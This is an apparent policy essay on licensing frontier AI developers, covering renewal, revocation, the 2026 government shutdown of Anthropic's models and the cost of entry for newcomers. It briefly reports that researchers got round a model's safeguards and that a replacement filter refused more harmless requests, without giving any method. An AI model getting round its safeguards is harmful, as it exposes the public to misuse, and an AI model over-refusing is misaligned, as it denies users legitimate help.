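A renewal expectancy is a legal or customary presumption that a licensee in good standing will have its licence renewed. American broadcasting developed one over several decades. In 1969 the FCC refused to renew the licence of WHDH, a Boston television station, and awarded the channel to a competitor. This alarmed other station owners, who had assumed that decent service was enough to keep a licence. The FCC spent years looking for a preference for incumbents that the courts would accept, and an appeals court approved one in 1982. Congress went further in 1996. The FCC must now renew a station's licence if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse, and it may consider a rival only after deciding against the incumbent.

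Cable operators received similar protection in 1984. A city can refuse to renew a franchise for poor past service, a serious breach of the contract, lack of money or skill, or an inadequate proposal for the future, but not because a rival has made a better offer. The operator can challenge a refusal in court.

Renewal expectancies have a sensible purpose. Companies will not invest if a slightly better proposal can take away their business, and customers dislike unnecessary changes of supplier. A regulator is also less able to pressure a licensee whose renewal depends on known rules. But in a capped AI scheme, renewal expectancies would make entry much harder for newcomers. With four licences on five-year terms, one would come free about every 12 years if incumbents lost one renewal in ten, and about every 630 years at the rate Zupan found.

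A government could protect incumbents against arbitrary refusal and still let newcomers in by renewing the licence of every licensee in good standing and adding a new licence at each renewal date if a qualified newcomer applied. This would gradually turn a capped scheme into an open one. If the government kept the number of licences fixed, it would have to accept that some competent licensees would lose theirs, and tell licensees so before they invested.

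### Short terms and long-lived data centres

No single licence term suits a frontier model and all the infrastructure used to train it. The model may be obsolete within a year. The chips are useful for perhaps five years, and the building, power lines and cooling can last for decades.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a data centre that will earn $3 billion a year for five years, or $15 billion in total, before interest. If its licence lasts three years and cannot be renewed, the developer earns only $9 billion and should not build. An even chance of renewal raises its expected earnings to $12 billion. So does the ability to rent out the data centre for $1.5 billion a year after the licence ends, even if renewal is impossible. A good rental market can therefore encourage investment as much as an even chance of renewal, without keeping newcomers out.

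AI is an easier case than cable because a developer that loses permission to train can rent its chips to another licensee or use them to run existing models. A cable network under the streets of Oakland could only serve Oakland. The chips would rent for less, though, if only three other companies could legally train at that scale.

A long licence is also risky because it might cover models far larger than any the regulator considered when it approved the developer's security and safety plans. If the compute used for frontier models keeps doubling every six months, a developer licensed in 2027 might be using about a thousand times as much by 2032. It would probably be sensible to approve data centres for around ten years and developers for around five, to inspect both during those terms, and to require separate permission for each training run that greatly exceeds the last one.

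E. Glen Weyl and Anthony Lee Zhang proposed another solution, designed for resources such as spectrum, in *Depreciating Licenses* (2022). The holder of a depreciating licence names a price every year, pays the government a fixed percentage of it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. In effect, a share of the licence returns to the government each year and the holder buys it back.

At a 10% rate, a holder that values its licence at $1 billion and names that price pays $100 million a year, and an entrant that can make better use of the licence can buy it for $1 billion. Naming $1.5 billion would deter some buyers but add $50 million a year to the fee. Naming $500 million would save $50 million a year but could force the holder to sell for half of what the licence is worth to it. Holders have more reason to invest than under short terms, because they can raise their price as their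 business improves and recover the value if someone buys them out. They have somewhat less reason to invest than under permanent ownership, because a higher price means a higher fee.

For AI, it is hard to decide what the buyer should get. If only the licence changes hands, the seller's price has to cover the damage to the rest of its business. A developer whose data centre would lose $8 billion in value without the licence would set a price of $9 billion and pay $900 million a year. If it could rent out the data centre and lose only $2 billion, it would set a price of $3 billion and pay $300 million a year. The government would also have to restrict purchases to developers that met the entry criteria and did not already hold a licence. Otherwise a rich incumbent could buy out every promising start-up, and the start-ups could not legally refuse.

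### Taking a licence away

A developer that loses its training licence still has its existing models. The regulator has to decide whether the developer may go on selling them, keep the weights without using them, or transfer them to someone else. It can order the developer to delete the weights, but they are easy to copy and nobody can prove that no copy exists. Selling the weights to another licensee would strengthen one of the remaining competitors. The government could take custody of the weights if it can protect them better than the developer did.

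The staff of a company that lost its licence would keep their knowledge and look for new jobs. Many would go to the remaining licensees, which would probably pay the most and have the largest clusters. A few might start a company, but under a strict cap it could not train a frontier model. The data centres might belong to a cloud company or serve as security for loans, so lenders would want them back in use quickly. The licensing law should also cover insolvency, since bankruptcy law prevented the FCC from cancelling NextWave's licences for non-payment.

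The hardest part of revoking a licence is limiting the disruption to the developer's customers. When an American bank fails, the authorities usually close it on a Friday and another bank opens its branches by Monday. Deposits are easy to move because a dollar is the same at any bank, but a hospital or software company that has built and tested a system around one AI model may need weeks to adapt it to another. A regulator can avoid much of this disruption by revoking the right to train while letting the developer keep selling its older models, unless those models are the danger. The threat to revoke a training licence is therefore more credible than the threat to revoke a deployment licence.

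The number of licensees also affects how willing officials are to revoke a licence. If ten developers have equal shares of the market and one closes, each of the others must grow by 11% to serve its customers. With four developers the figure is 33%, and with two the other must double in size and becomes a monopolist. A cap on licences is supposed to make developers careful by giving them a valuable licence to lose, but it also makes officials more reluctant to take that licence away.

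Arthur Andersen shows how quickly a penalty can destroy a large firm and how its loss can protect the firms that remain. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and employed about 28,000 people in the United States. In March 2002 the Justice Department announced that the firm had been indicted for obstructing justice because employees had destroyed documents about Enron, a client that had failed in an accounting scandal. Clients left before the trial began. After a jury convicted the firm in June, it agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but the firm had already collapsed.

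Most of Andersen's public clients moved to the other four large firms. GAO reported in 2003 that those four audited more than 78% of American public companies, and 99% by sales. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted serious wrongdoing over illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors let it pay $456 million and accept outside monitoring instead of taking it to trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three large firms. If so, Andersen's destruction weakened the threat of prosecution against its competitors.

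An AI regulator would face a similar problem, though its threats would affect some licensees more than others. Google could survive a long suspension on its advertising income. A start-up might lose its investors on the day the regulator announced an investigation, even if it was later cleared.

A regulator can make its threat to revoke a licence more believable by planning how the service would continue afterwards. In 2009 National Express could no longer afford the payments it had promised for Britain's East Coast rail franchise. The government took over the service through a company it owned, and the trains kept running. The equivalent for AI would be a plan, agreed when the licence is granted, for another company to run the licensee's models for a few months. Smaller penalties are also useful, such as fines, limits on compute, a ban on new training runs, or the removal of the managers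 responsible.

### The June 2026 order and the Anthropic shutdown

In 2026 the US government restricted frontier models several times without a licensing law. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help to select.

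Section 3(c) states, in a disclaimer officials have often cited since, that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it does not restrict agencies' powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government merely for breaking the promise that the process was voluntary.

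Anthropic released two versions of its new model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a few partners for defensive security work, while the public got Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, then found a way round some of the safeguards.

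On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to give any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* quotes the letter that exempted organisations on an attached list and Anthropic's foreign staff. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

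Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a method that could help to make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. If Sacks is right, waiting for a full hearing could have given attackers weeks to use a publicly available tool.

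Anthropic argued that the method exposed only routine defensive work. It reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the method in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. These claims come from an interested party, although Anthropic said that CAISI, the federal testing centre, had examined the safeguards and considered them extremely strong. The government has not published evidence that would settle the dispute.

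Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and that the rules for such letters did not require them to. Asked why the next developer would cooperate voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

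The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends Fable a question never receives its weights or source code, and that the department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. One provision the department cited concerned military intelligence in particular countries, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country. The government could answer that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible for weights and possibly for certain dangerous answers, but less so for all use of a model. He noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote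 access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that depended on the models, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). The case ended after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The lawsuit therefore produced no ruling on whether the government had the power it had used.

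### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The government asked OpenAI to limit access to its next model, GPT-5.6, and on 26 June the company released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). After more tests by CAISI and meetings with officials, OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July.

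Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as the administration giving OpenAI a green light. A White House official rejected the description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies made their own release decisions. Legally, the official was right about GPT-5.6, since no published order prohibited its release. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw two models, so refusing would have been a large risk.

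The White House said it finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but did not publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August. Two days later, a source told Fortune that only a handful of companies had attended (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

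Secrecy is a particular problem for newcomers. Reddy notes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that because the test is classified, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Companies that have seen the framework can plan their releases around it, whereas a start-up has to raise money without knowing whether it will face a delay. Open models are reportedly exempt from the review, but their developers cannot be sure that the exemption will last or that officials will not use other powers against them.

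Keeping parts of the framework secret may be justified. A published cyber test could help developers train models to pass it, and details of what worries the NSA could help attackers. These reasons apply to the test questions and perhaps to the exact threshold, but they are much weaker for the deadlines, the rules for choosing trusted partners, and the name of the official who decides.

On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies to obtain the framework and its legal basis (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in PBS News' *AP sources*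 (2026) that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. That raised doubts about whether its technical findings would stay separate from political decisions.

### Whether this amounted to licensing

The 12 June letter imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, though under export law and only for foreign users. In practice, it suspended a product already on sale. OpenAI's case is less clear, because it agreed to a request. Calling the whole arrangement a licensing system means inferring that other developers now believe they cannot refuse such a request. Kessler's testimony supports that inference, but nobody has tested it by refusing.

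The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's actions together have the same effect as licensing. The left-leaning think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been justified, and that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It objects to a president exercising that power alone and in secret. An administration could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or delay the competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested. The article does not show that either has happened, but it points to the Pentagon's long dispute with Anthropic, which makes it harder to trust the government's motives.

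The libertarian Cato Institute usually opposes licensing, but Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, concludes that the informal system may be worse than an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. A drug company can at least find out what standard it must meet, read the reasons for a refusal and appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public learned about Amazon's complaint from the press. Londoño does not endorse a licensing agency, however, because he fears that formal licensing would also lead to political favouritism and delay.

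### Grounds, deadlines and appeals

Some of these protections are missing because the licences rely on export law. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the rules on notice before a suspension and the usual right to ask a court to review an agency's action. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it has more difficulty challenging a decision solely for poor reasoning. Congress could restore the ordinary rules for AI models and add stricter ones.

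Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, offers the most detailed plan of this kind. An independent agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If someone reported an urgent danger later, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. An outside evaluator would have to confirm the problem, and the agency would have to publish an unclassified version of its findings. If it did not complete a written decision within 30 days, the order would lapse. The response would depend on what the evaluators found:

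| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | A fix and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Release with conditions, narrower access and more record-keeping |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and compulsory fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, classified review and involvement of other agencies |

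The June case belonged in the first row by Anthropic's account and in the third or fourth by Sacks's. The scale of responses therefore helps only if the government and the developer both trust whoever makes the finding. Using the scale also requires a larger staff. Rasser reports that CAISI had about 30 people and had received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, while one estimate of what it needs is $84 million a year.

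Rasser's 30-day limit would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 18 days. The 72-hour check might have, if the evaluators had agreed with Anthropic that weaker models could do the same things. The early deadline therefore matters more for a model that is already on sale. But if orders lapse automatically, an understaffed agency could miss its deadline and let a dangerous model back on the market. A judge could be allowed to extend the order briefly if the agency showed evidence of serious danger.

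An appeal also has to be fast. S. 5616 would allow 90 days to decide one, which might be tolerable for an unreleased model but is far too long for customers who have lost a service. Courts can act within days by temporarily blocking an order, and judges can read classified evidence in private. The Legion case suggests that both customers and developers should be able to sue, because a developer may prefer to negotiate quietly with officials who will decide on its next model. Courts can sometimes rule after an order has ended if the same dispute is likely to recur and each order ends before a normal lawsuit could finish.

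Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would need to pass a law giving the regulator clear authority, because courts expect Congress to explicitly authorise decisions of great economic importance. They see little constitutional difficulty with approval rules in general, but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and from when. For example, the law could give an applicant a right to a decision by a fixed date, and a licensee a right to reasons and a hearing, without promising either a permanent licence. These rights would help newcomers more than incumbents, because newcomers rarely have direct access to cabinet secretaries.

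## Contestability: whether a new firm could enter

The rules on allocation and renewal determine when a licence becomes available to a newcomer. Whether a newcomer could take it up also depends on the cost of building a frontier model, which would be high with or without licensing. Economists call a market contestable if the threat of entry is enough to discipline the firms already in it. If frontier AI were contestable, even a scheme with two or three licensees might do customers little harm, as long as new applicants could get licences quickly.

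### The theory of contestable markets

William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed the theory of contestable markets in a 1982 book. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol 1982) defines a perfectly contestable market as one in which newcomers can use the same technology as incumbents and customers think their products are as good. A newcomer can also enter, sell and leave before incumbents change their prices, and it recovers what it spent on entering, apart from normal wear. Even a monopolist then earns only a normal profit, because any higher price invites "hit-and-run entry" by a firm that undercuts it, collects the profit and leaves. Baumol offered this as a benchmark and accepted that real markets rarely meet it.

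Suppose that serving a market costs $100 million a year and the incumbent charges $140 million. A newcomer offers the same service for $130 million and wins all the customers. If the incumbent takes six months to cut its price, the newcomer makes a profit of $15 million and leaves. Now suppose that entering also requires $20 million of advertising, a sunk cost that the newcomer can't recover when it leaves. The newcomer would lose $5 million, so it stays out and the incumbent keeps earning $40 million a year. Entry depends on both the sunk cost and how quickly the incumbent responds. If the incumbent could match the lower price within a day, the newcomer would earn only about $80,000 before advertising, and a sunk cost of $100,000 would be enough to keep it out.

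*Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition* (Stiglitz, 1987) argues that even a small sunk cost can keep a second firm out if competition after entry would be fierce. If two firms selling the same product would compete until neither made a profit, the second could never recover its sunk cost. It therefore stays out, and the first charges the monopoly price. Stiglitz thought that contestability theory fitted worst in industries with rapid technological change, because most research spending is sunk. In his model, a subsidy for entrants could benefit customers, though he doubted that governments could tell when one was justified.

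### What happened to airlines

Supporters of the theory often cited airlines, because an airline that abandons a route can fly its planes somewhere else. The United States deregulated its domestic airlines in 1978, which gave economists a good test of it.

Whinston and Collins (1990), in *Entry, Contestability, and Deregulated Airline Markets*, studied 24 announcements of new routes by People Express, a low-fare airline, in 1984 and 1985. An average incumbent on one of these routes lost $3–6 million in market value. In a contestable market, share prices should not have reacted, because incumbents would have had no excess profit to lose. Incumbents' fares on the routes also fell by about 35% after People Express arrived, so the possibility of entry had kept fares down much less than entry did. People Express had some cost advantages over older airlines, which complicates the comparison. But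 incumbents would not have lost so much unless they had been earning excess profits or had sunk costs, and contestability theory assumes that they had neither.

Part of the explanation is that an airline needed more than planes. Morrison and Winston (1989), in *Enhancing the Performance of the Deregulated Air Transportation System*, estimated how much passengers valued the advantages of established airlines. For a round trip in 1983, a frequent-flyer programme was worth about $32 to passengers, a hub at either end $26 and the status of a major airline $16. A newcomer had to make up for these with lower fares or better service.

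Potential entrants still had some effect on fares. Hurdle, Johnson and colleagues (1989) rejected perfect contestability too, but found that fares depended partly on how many potential entrants could serve a route without a serious disadvantage of scale. The best evidence that the threat of entry lowers fares comes from Goolsbee and Syverson's (2008) study of Southwest Airlines. Incumbents cut their fares when Southwest served both ends of a route but did not yet fly between them, and more than half of its total effect on their fares came before its first flight on the route. By then, Southwest had paid for gates, staff and advertising in both cities. *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (2025) got unclear results on price.

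The Department of Transportation relied too heavily on contestability theory. According to Kleit's *Competition without Apology* (1991), it allowed a series of airline mergers in the 1980s, expecting the threat of entry to hold fares down. By 1988, passengers at the eight most concentrated hub airports were paying about 19% more than the national average. Kleit thinks better service may explain some of the difference. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it assumed that an open application process would keep a handful of licensees competitive. The closest AI equivalent of an entrant like Southwest Airlines is a company that already has a large cluster and a research team but no frontier model, and few such companies exist.

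### What entry costs and what a failed entrant recovers

Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train. This figure includes energy but only a share of the chips' price, based on how much of their working life the run used. They also found that the cost of the largest runs was rising by a factor of 2.4 a year. If that trend has continued, a leading run now costs roughly $1 billion.

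The final run is only part of the expense. The same group later estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than the final runs of models it released. Data centres cost far more. At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. A newcomer doesn't need to match these sums, since much of this capacity serves existing customers, but it does have to keep buying. Each year the industry adds about 2.5 times as much AI computing capacity as it did the year before, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, so a cluster equal to 1% of this year's additions would equal only 0.4% of next year's.

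A failed developer can resell its buildings and chips, though not at full price. It can't recover what it spent on salaries and on computing for training. The model itself loses value quickly, because within months anyone can download a free one that is as good. An entrant that spent $3 billion on chips and buildings and $2 billion on everything else would lose $3.5 billion if it gave up and sold the chips and buildings for half price. If incumbents took six months to respond, hit-and-run entry would pay only if the entrant earned profits at a rate of more than $7 billion a year in the meantime.

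Renting chips avoids the risk of owning unwanted ones, but it doesn't remove the sunk cost. A developer that leases a cluster has nothing to sell until the model is finished, whereas an airline that leases a plane can sell seats on the first flight. Renting a large cluster also usually means committing for a year or more.

Inflection, a start-up that raised $1.3 billion in 2023, gave up competing at the frontier in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely to license its models. Exits like this encourage investors to fund entrants, but they also strengthen large companies. A rule against selling a licensed start-up to an incumbent would therefore protect competition after entry but make entry riskier. An exception for start-ups that are about to fail would reduce that risk.

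Access to technology is less of an obstacle than money. Developers publish some of their methods, and researchers take much of what they know with them when they change companies. But these researchers are expensive to hire. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company whose chief executive came to lead Meta's AI work. Meta also reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each.

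Incumbents also improve their models faster than an entrant can build one. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 by the start of September and Fable 5.2 by early November. If a developer had begun a five-month training run in June to match Fable 5, Anthropic would have released two better models by the time it finished. Wealth doesn't guarantee that a company will keep up. Google has its own chips and enormous profits, yet Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that its Gemini models were the closest they had been to the frontier since February.

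### Renting from a competitor

Three companies control about two thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity, and all three also develop AI, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). Most start-ups would have to rent capacity from one of them or from a smaller provider with fewer chips.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a related problem, in which an AI company sells app developers access to its model while competing with them through its own app. Giving rivals slower or less reliable service wins customers for the company's app but loses the fees of rivals that leave. In the model, the company discriminates more when its own app is very profitable, and less when access fees are high or rivals can easily leave. A cloud company that rents out training chips and has its own AI business faces the same choice. Suppose it earns $300 million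 a year from a start-up, and delaying the start-up's next chip delivery would protect $200 million of profit in its own AI business. If the delay has a 50% chance of driving the start-up away, the expected loss is $150 million, so the delay pays. If the start-up can move easily and the chance is 80%, the expected loss is $240 million and the delay doesn't pay.

An entrant is therefore safer if it can run on several providers' chips, as Anthropic does, but adapting software to each kind of chip takes engineers that a small firm may not have. Cloud companies have also funded a good deal of entry. Amazon and Google each invested billions in Anthropic, and Microsoft invested billions in OpenAI.

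Licensing would give cloud companies another way to hold back start-ups that rent computers from them, because a start-up would need its provider's security evidence to complete its licence application. The provider could delay this evidence for months without breaking its contract. The regulator could prevent this by requiring providers to supply the evidence within, say, 30 days.

### Who has come close since 2023

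Several companies have reached the frontier or come within a few months of it since 2023. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for some of them, from the day a proprietary model first reached the same score as their model to the day their model's weights became public. The table gives these lags where available.

| Developer | Main source of money | Model | Lag at release | Would a US training licence have applied? |
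|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Its own profits | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 71 days | At 10^25 FLOP, but not at 10^26 |
| DeepSeek | A Chinese hedge fund | R1, January 2025 | 130 days | No, because it trained in China |
| xAI | Elon Musk and outside investors | Grok 3, February 2025 | Not measured | At either threshold |
| Moonshot | Chinese investors, including Alibaba | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days | No, because it trained in China |
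| Amazon | Its own profits | Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days | Depends on its training compute |

xAI is the best American example of a new company catching up. Musk founded it in March 2023, and Grok 3 was among the leading models less than two years later. It had raised about $12 billion in 2024 alone and built the first stage of its Memphis data centre in 122 days. Few other founders could have raised that much so quickly. Outside estimates put Grok 3's training compute at several times 10^26 FLOP, so xAI would have needed a licence under most proposals. It published a draft safety framework only in February 2025, the month in which it released the model. A regulator that required a finished framework before training would therefore probably have delayed xAI by several months, and supporters of licensing might consider that a good result.

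DeepSeek's entry looked much cheaper, but the $5.6 million it reported covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which it based R1. DeepSeek arrived at that figure by pricing about 2.8 million chip-hours at a rent of $2 an hour. It excluded research, earlier experiments and salaries, and DeepSeek's parent had already bought thousands of chips for its trading business. V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, on a composite score from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

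DeepSeek's low-cost training run for V3 would also have fallen below a trigger threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the company would not have needed a licence even if it had been American. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters in use and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same calculation gives about 3 × 10^24 for Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, so an American Moonshot would not have needed a licence either.

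Meta and Amazon were two of the richest companies in the world before they started. Amazon announced its first family of large language models in 2023, so it took more than three years to get within six months of the leaders. Meta had to try again after Llama 4, and its newer family is called Muse (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*). Moonshot is the closest of the five to an ordinary venture-backed start-up, and an American training licence would not apply to it. A US deployment licence could stop American companies from selling Moonshot's Kimi models as a service, but it could not withdraw weights that people had already downloaded.

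A strict American licence might therefore keep out domestic start-ups while Chinese developers kept catching up. American incumbents would still face some competition, mostly from models that match the ones they sold several months ago. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on one index, at 60% of the price. Even so, closed models have about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to research that Brookings cites. The threat from followers seems to hold down the price of older capabilities much more than that of the newest ones.

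### How far behind the followers are

On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier by Raschka's measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until an open-weight developer releases a better model.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026. On cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure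 may be more reliable. All these estimates leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released.

A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on cybersecurity, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A regulator therefore couldn't safely exempt entrants just because their models were half a year behind.

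### An entrant's route to a licence

In a country where training above 10^25 FLOP requires a licence, a start-up with 100 staff that wants to train a frontier model would first build a smaller one to show investors and the regulator what it can do. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which is within reach of an ordinary start-up. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model released in January 2026 by Arcee, an American company of about 30 people. Arcee reportedly spent about $20 million on the whole project.

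The start-up then applies for a licence to train with 10^26 FLOP. The run would cost about $140 million and take 145 days on 20,000 chips. If the start-up reserves the chips before it applies, it pays about $350 million a year for them while it waits, or two and a half times the cost of the run. If it doesn't reserve them, they may not be available by the time it gets the licence.

A start-up also has to raise money before it knows whether it will get a licence. Suppose the whole project costs $2 billion, including experiments and later, larger runs, and has a 30% chance of producing a company worth $10 billion. Without a licensing scheme, investors would expect to gain $1 billion on average. Suppose the regulator approves 60% of such applications. If investors can wait for the decision before spending anything, their expected gain falls to $600 million, which is still attractive. If they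 have to commit the full $2 billion first and recover nothing after a refusal, they expect to lose $200 million and will not invest. If they can recover half after a refusal, they expect to gain $200 million. An early decision would therefore help this start-up more than a modest increase in its chance of approval. If investors had to commit everything in advance, that chance would have to rise from 60% to 67% for them to break even.

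A year's wait would also leave a developer further behind the leaders. If it made no progress while it waited, a developer that started three months behind would end up 15 months behind, and one that started six months behind would end up 18. If the leaders' compute keeps doubling every six months, they would be using four times as much by the end of the wait as at the start. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind, which meant that the leading closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. At the same rate of progress, falling another 12 months behind would raise that ratio to about eight.

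Most start-ups would still make progress while waiting for a licence, since they could continue research below the threshold and build on other developers' open models. If a start-up progressed half as fast as the leaders, a one-year delay would put it six months further behind rather than 12. A provisional licence would reduce the lost time further. The delay would also do less harm if incumbents had to wait just as long for new permission for their own larger runs, although they would have revenue in the meantime.

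The table compares the cost that licensing adds with the $2 billion that the project would cost anyway. It uses the earlier illustrative figure of $100 million a year for compliance and an assumed cost of $1 million a year per employee.

| Added cost | Decision in 60 days | Decision in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | $58 million | $350 million |
| Staff during the wait | $16 million | $100 million |
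| First year of compliance | $100 million | $100 million |
| Total | $174 million | $550 million |
| Share of the $2 billion project | 9% | 28% |

On these assumptions, most of the barrier to entry would exist even without licensing, and a prompt regulator would add fairly little to it. A slow regulator would add more than three times as much, mainly through delay rather than the safety requirements. These totals leave out the risk of being refused a licence, which matters most in a capped scheme. A reserved licence would reduce that risk, but the start-up would still need the original $2 billion.

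### Whether cheaper training would reopen entry

Training a model to a given level of capability becomes cheaper every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes $1 billion of compute today would take about $350 million in a year, even if chips got no cheaper. But incumbents can use the same improvements. If spending on the largest runs continues to grow 2.4-fold a year, they will be training $2.4 billion models by then, and an entrant with $1 billion could beat today's best model and still be behind them.

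*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that developers might be approaching the limits of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. If progress came instead from methods such as "reasoning", in which a model works through a problem before answering, many more companies might build frontier models.

A new method for training reasoning models did give followers an opening, though money soon mattered again. DeepSeek reported spending about $294,000 on the extra training that turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was at its smallest when R1 came out in January 2025. The leading companies then applied far more compute to the new method. By July 2025, xAI said it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)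 for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

The next change in training methods could favour incumbents. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have much more of this feedback than a start-up, and the start-up could not rent it from a cloud provider as it can computing power. A regulator could require incumbents to share some of it, but the need to protect users' privacy would limit how much.

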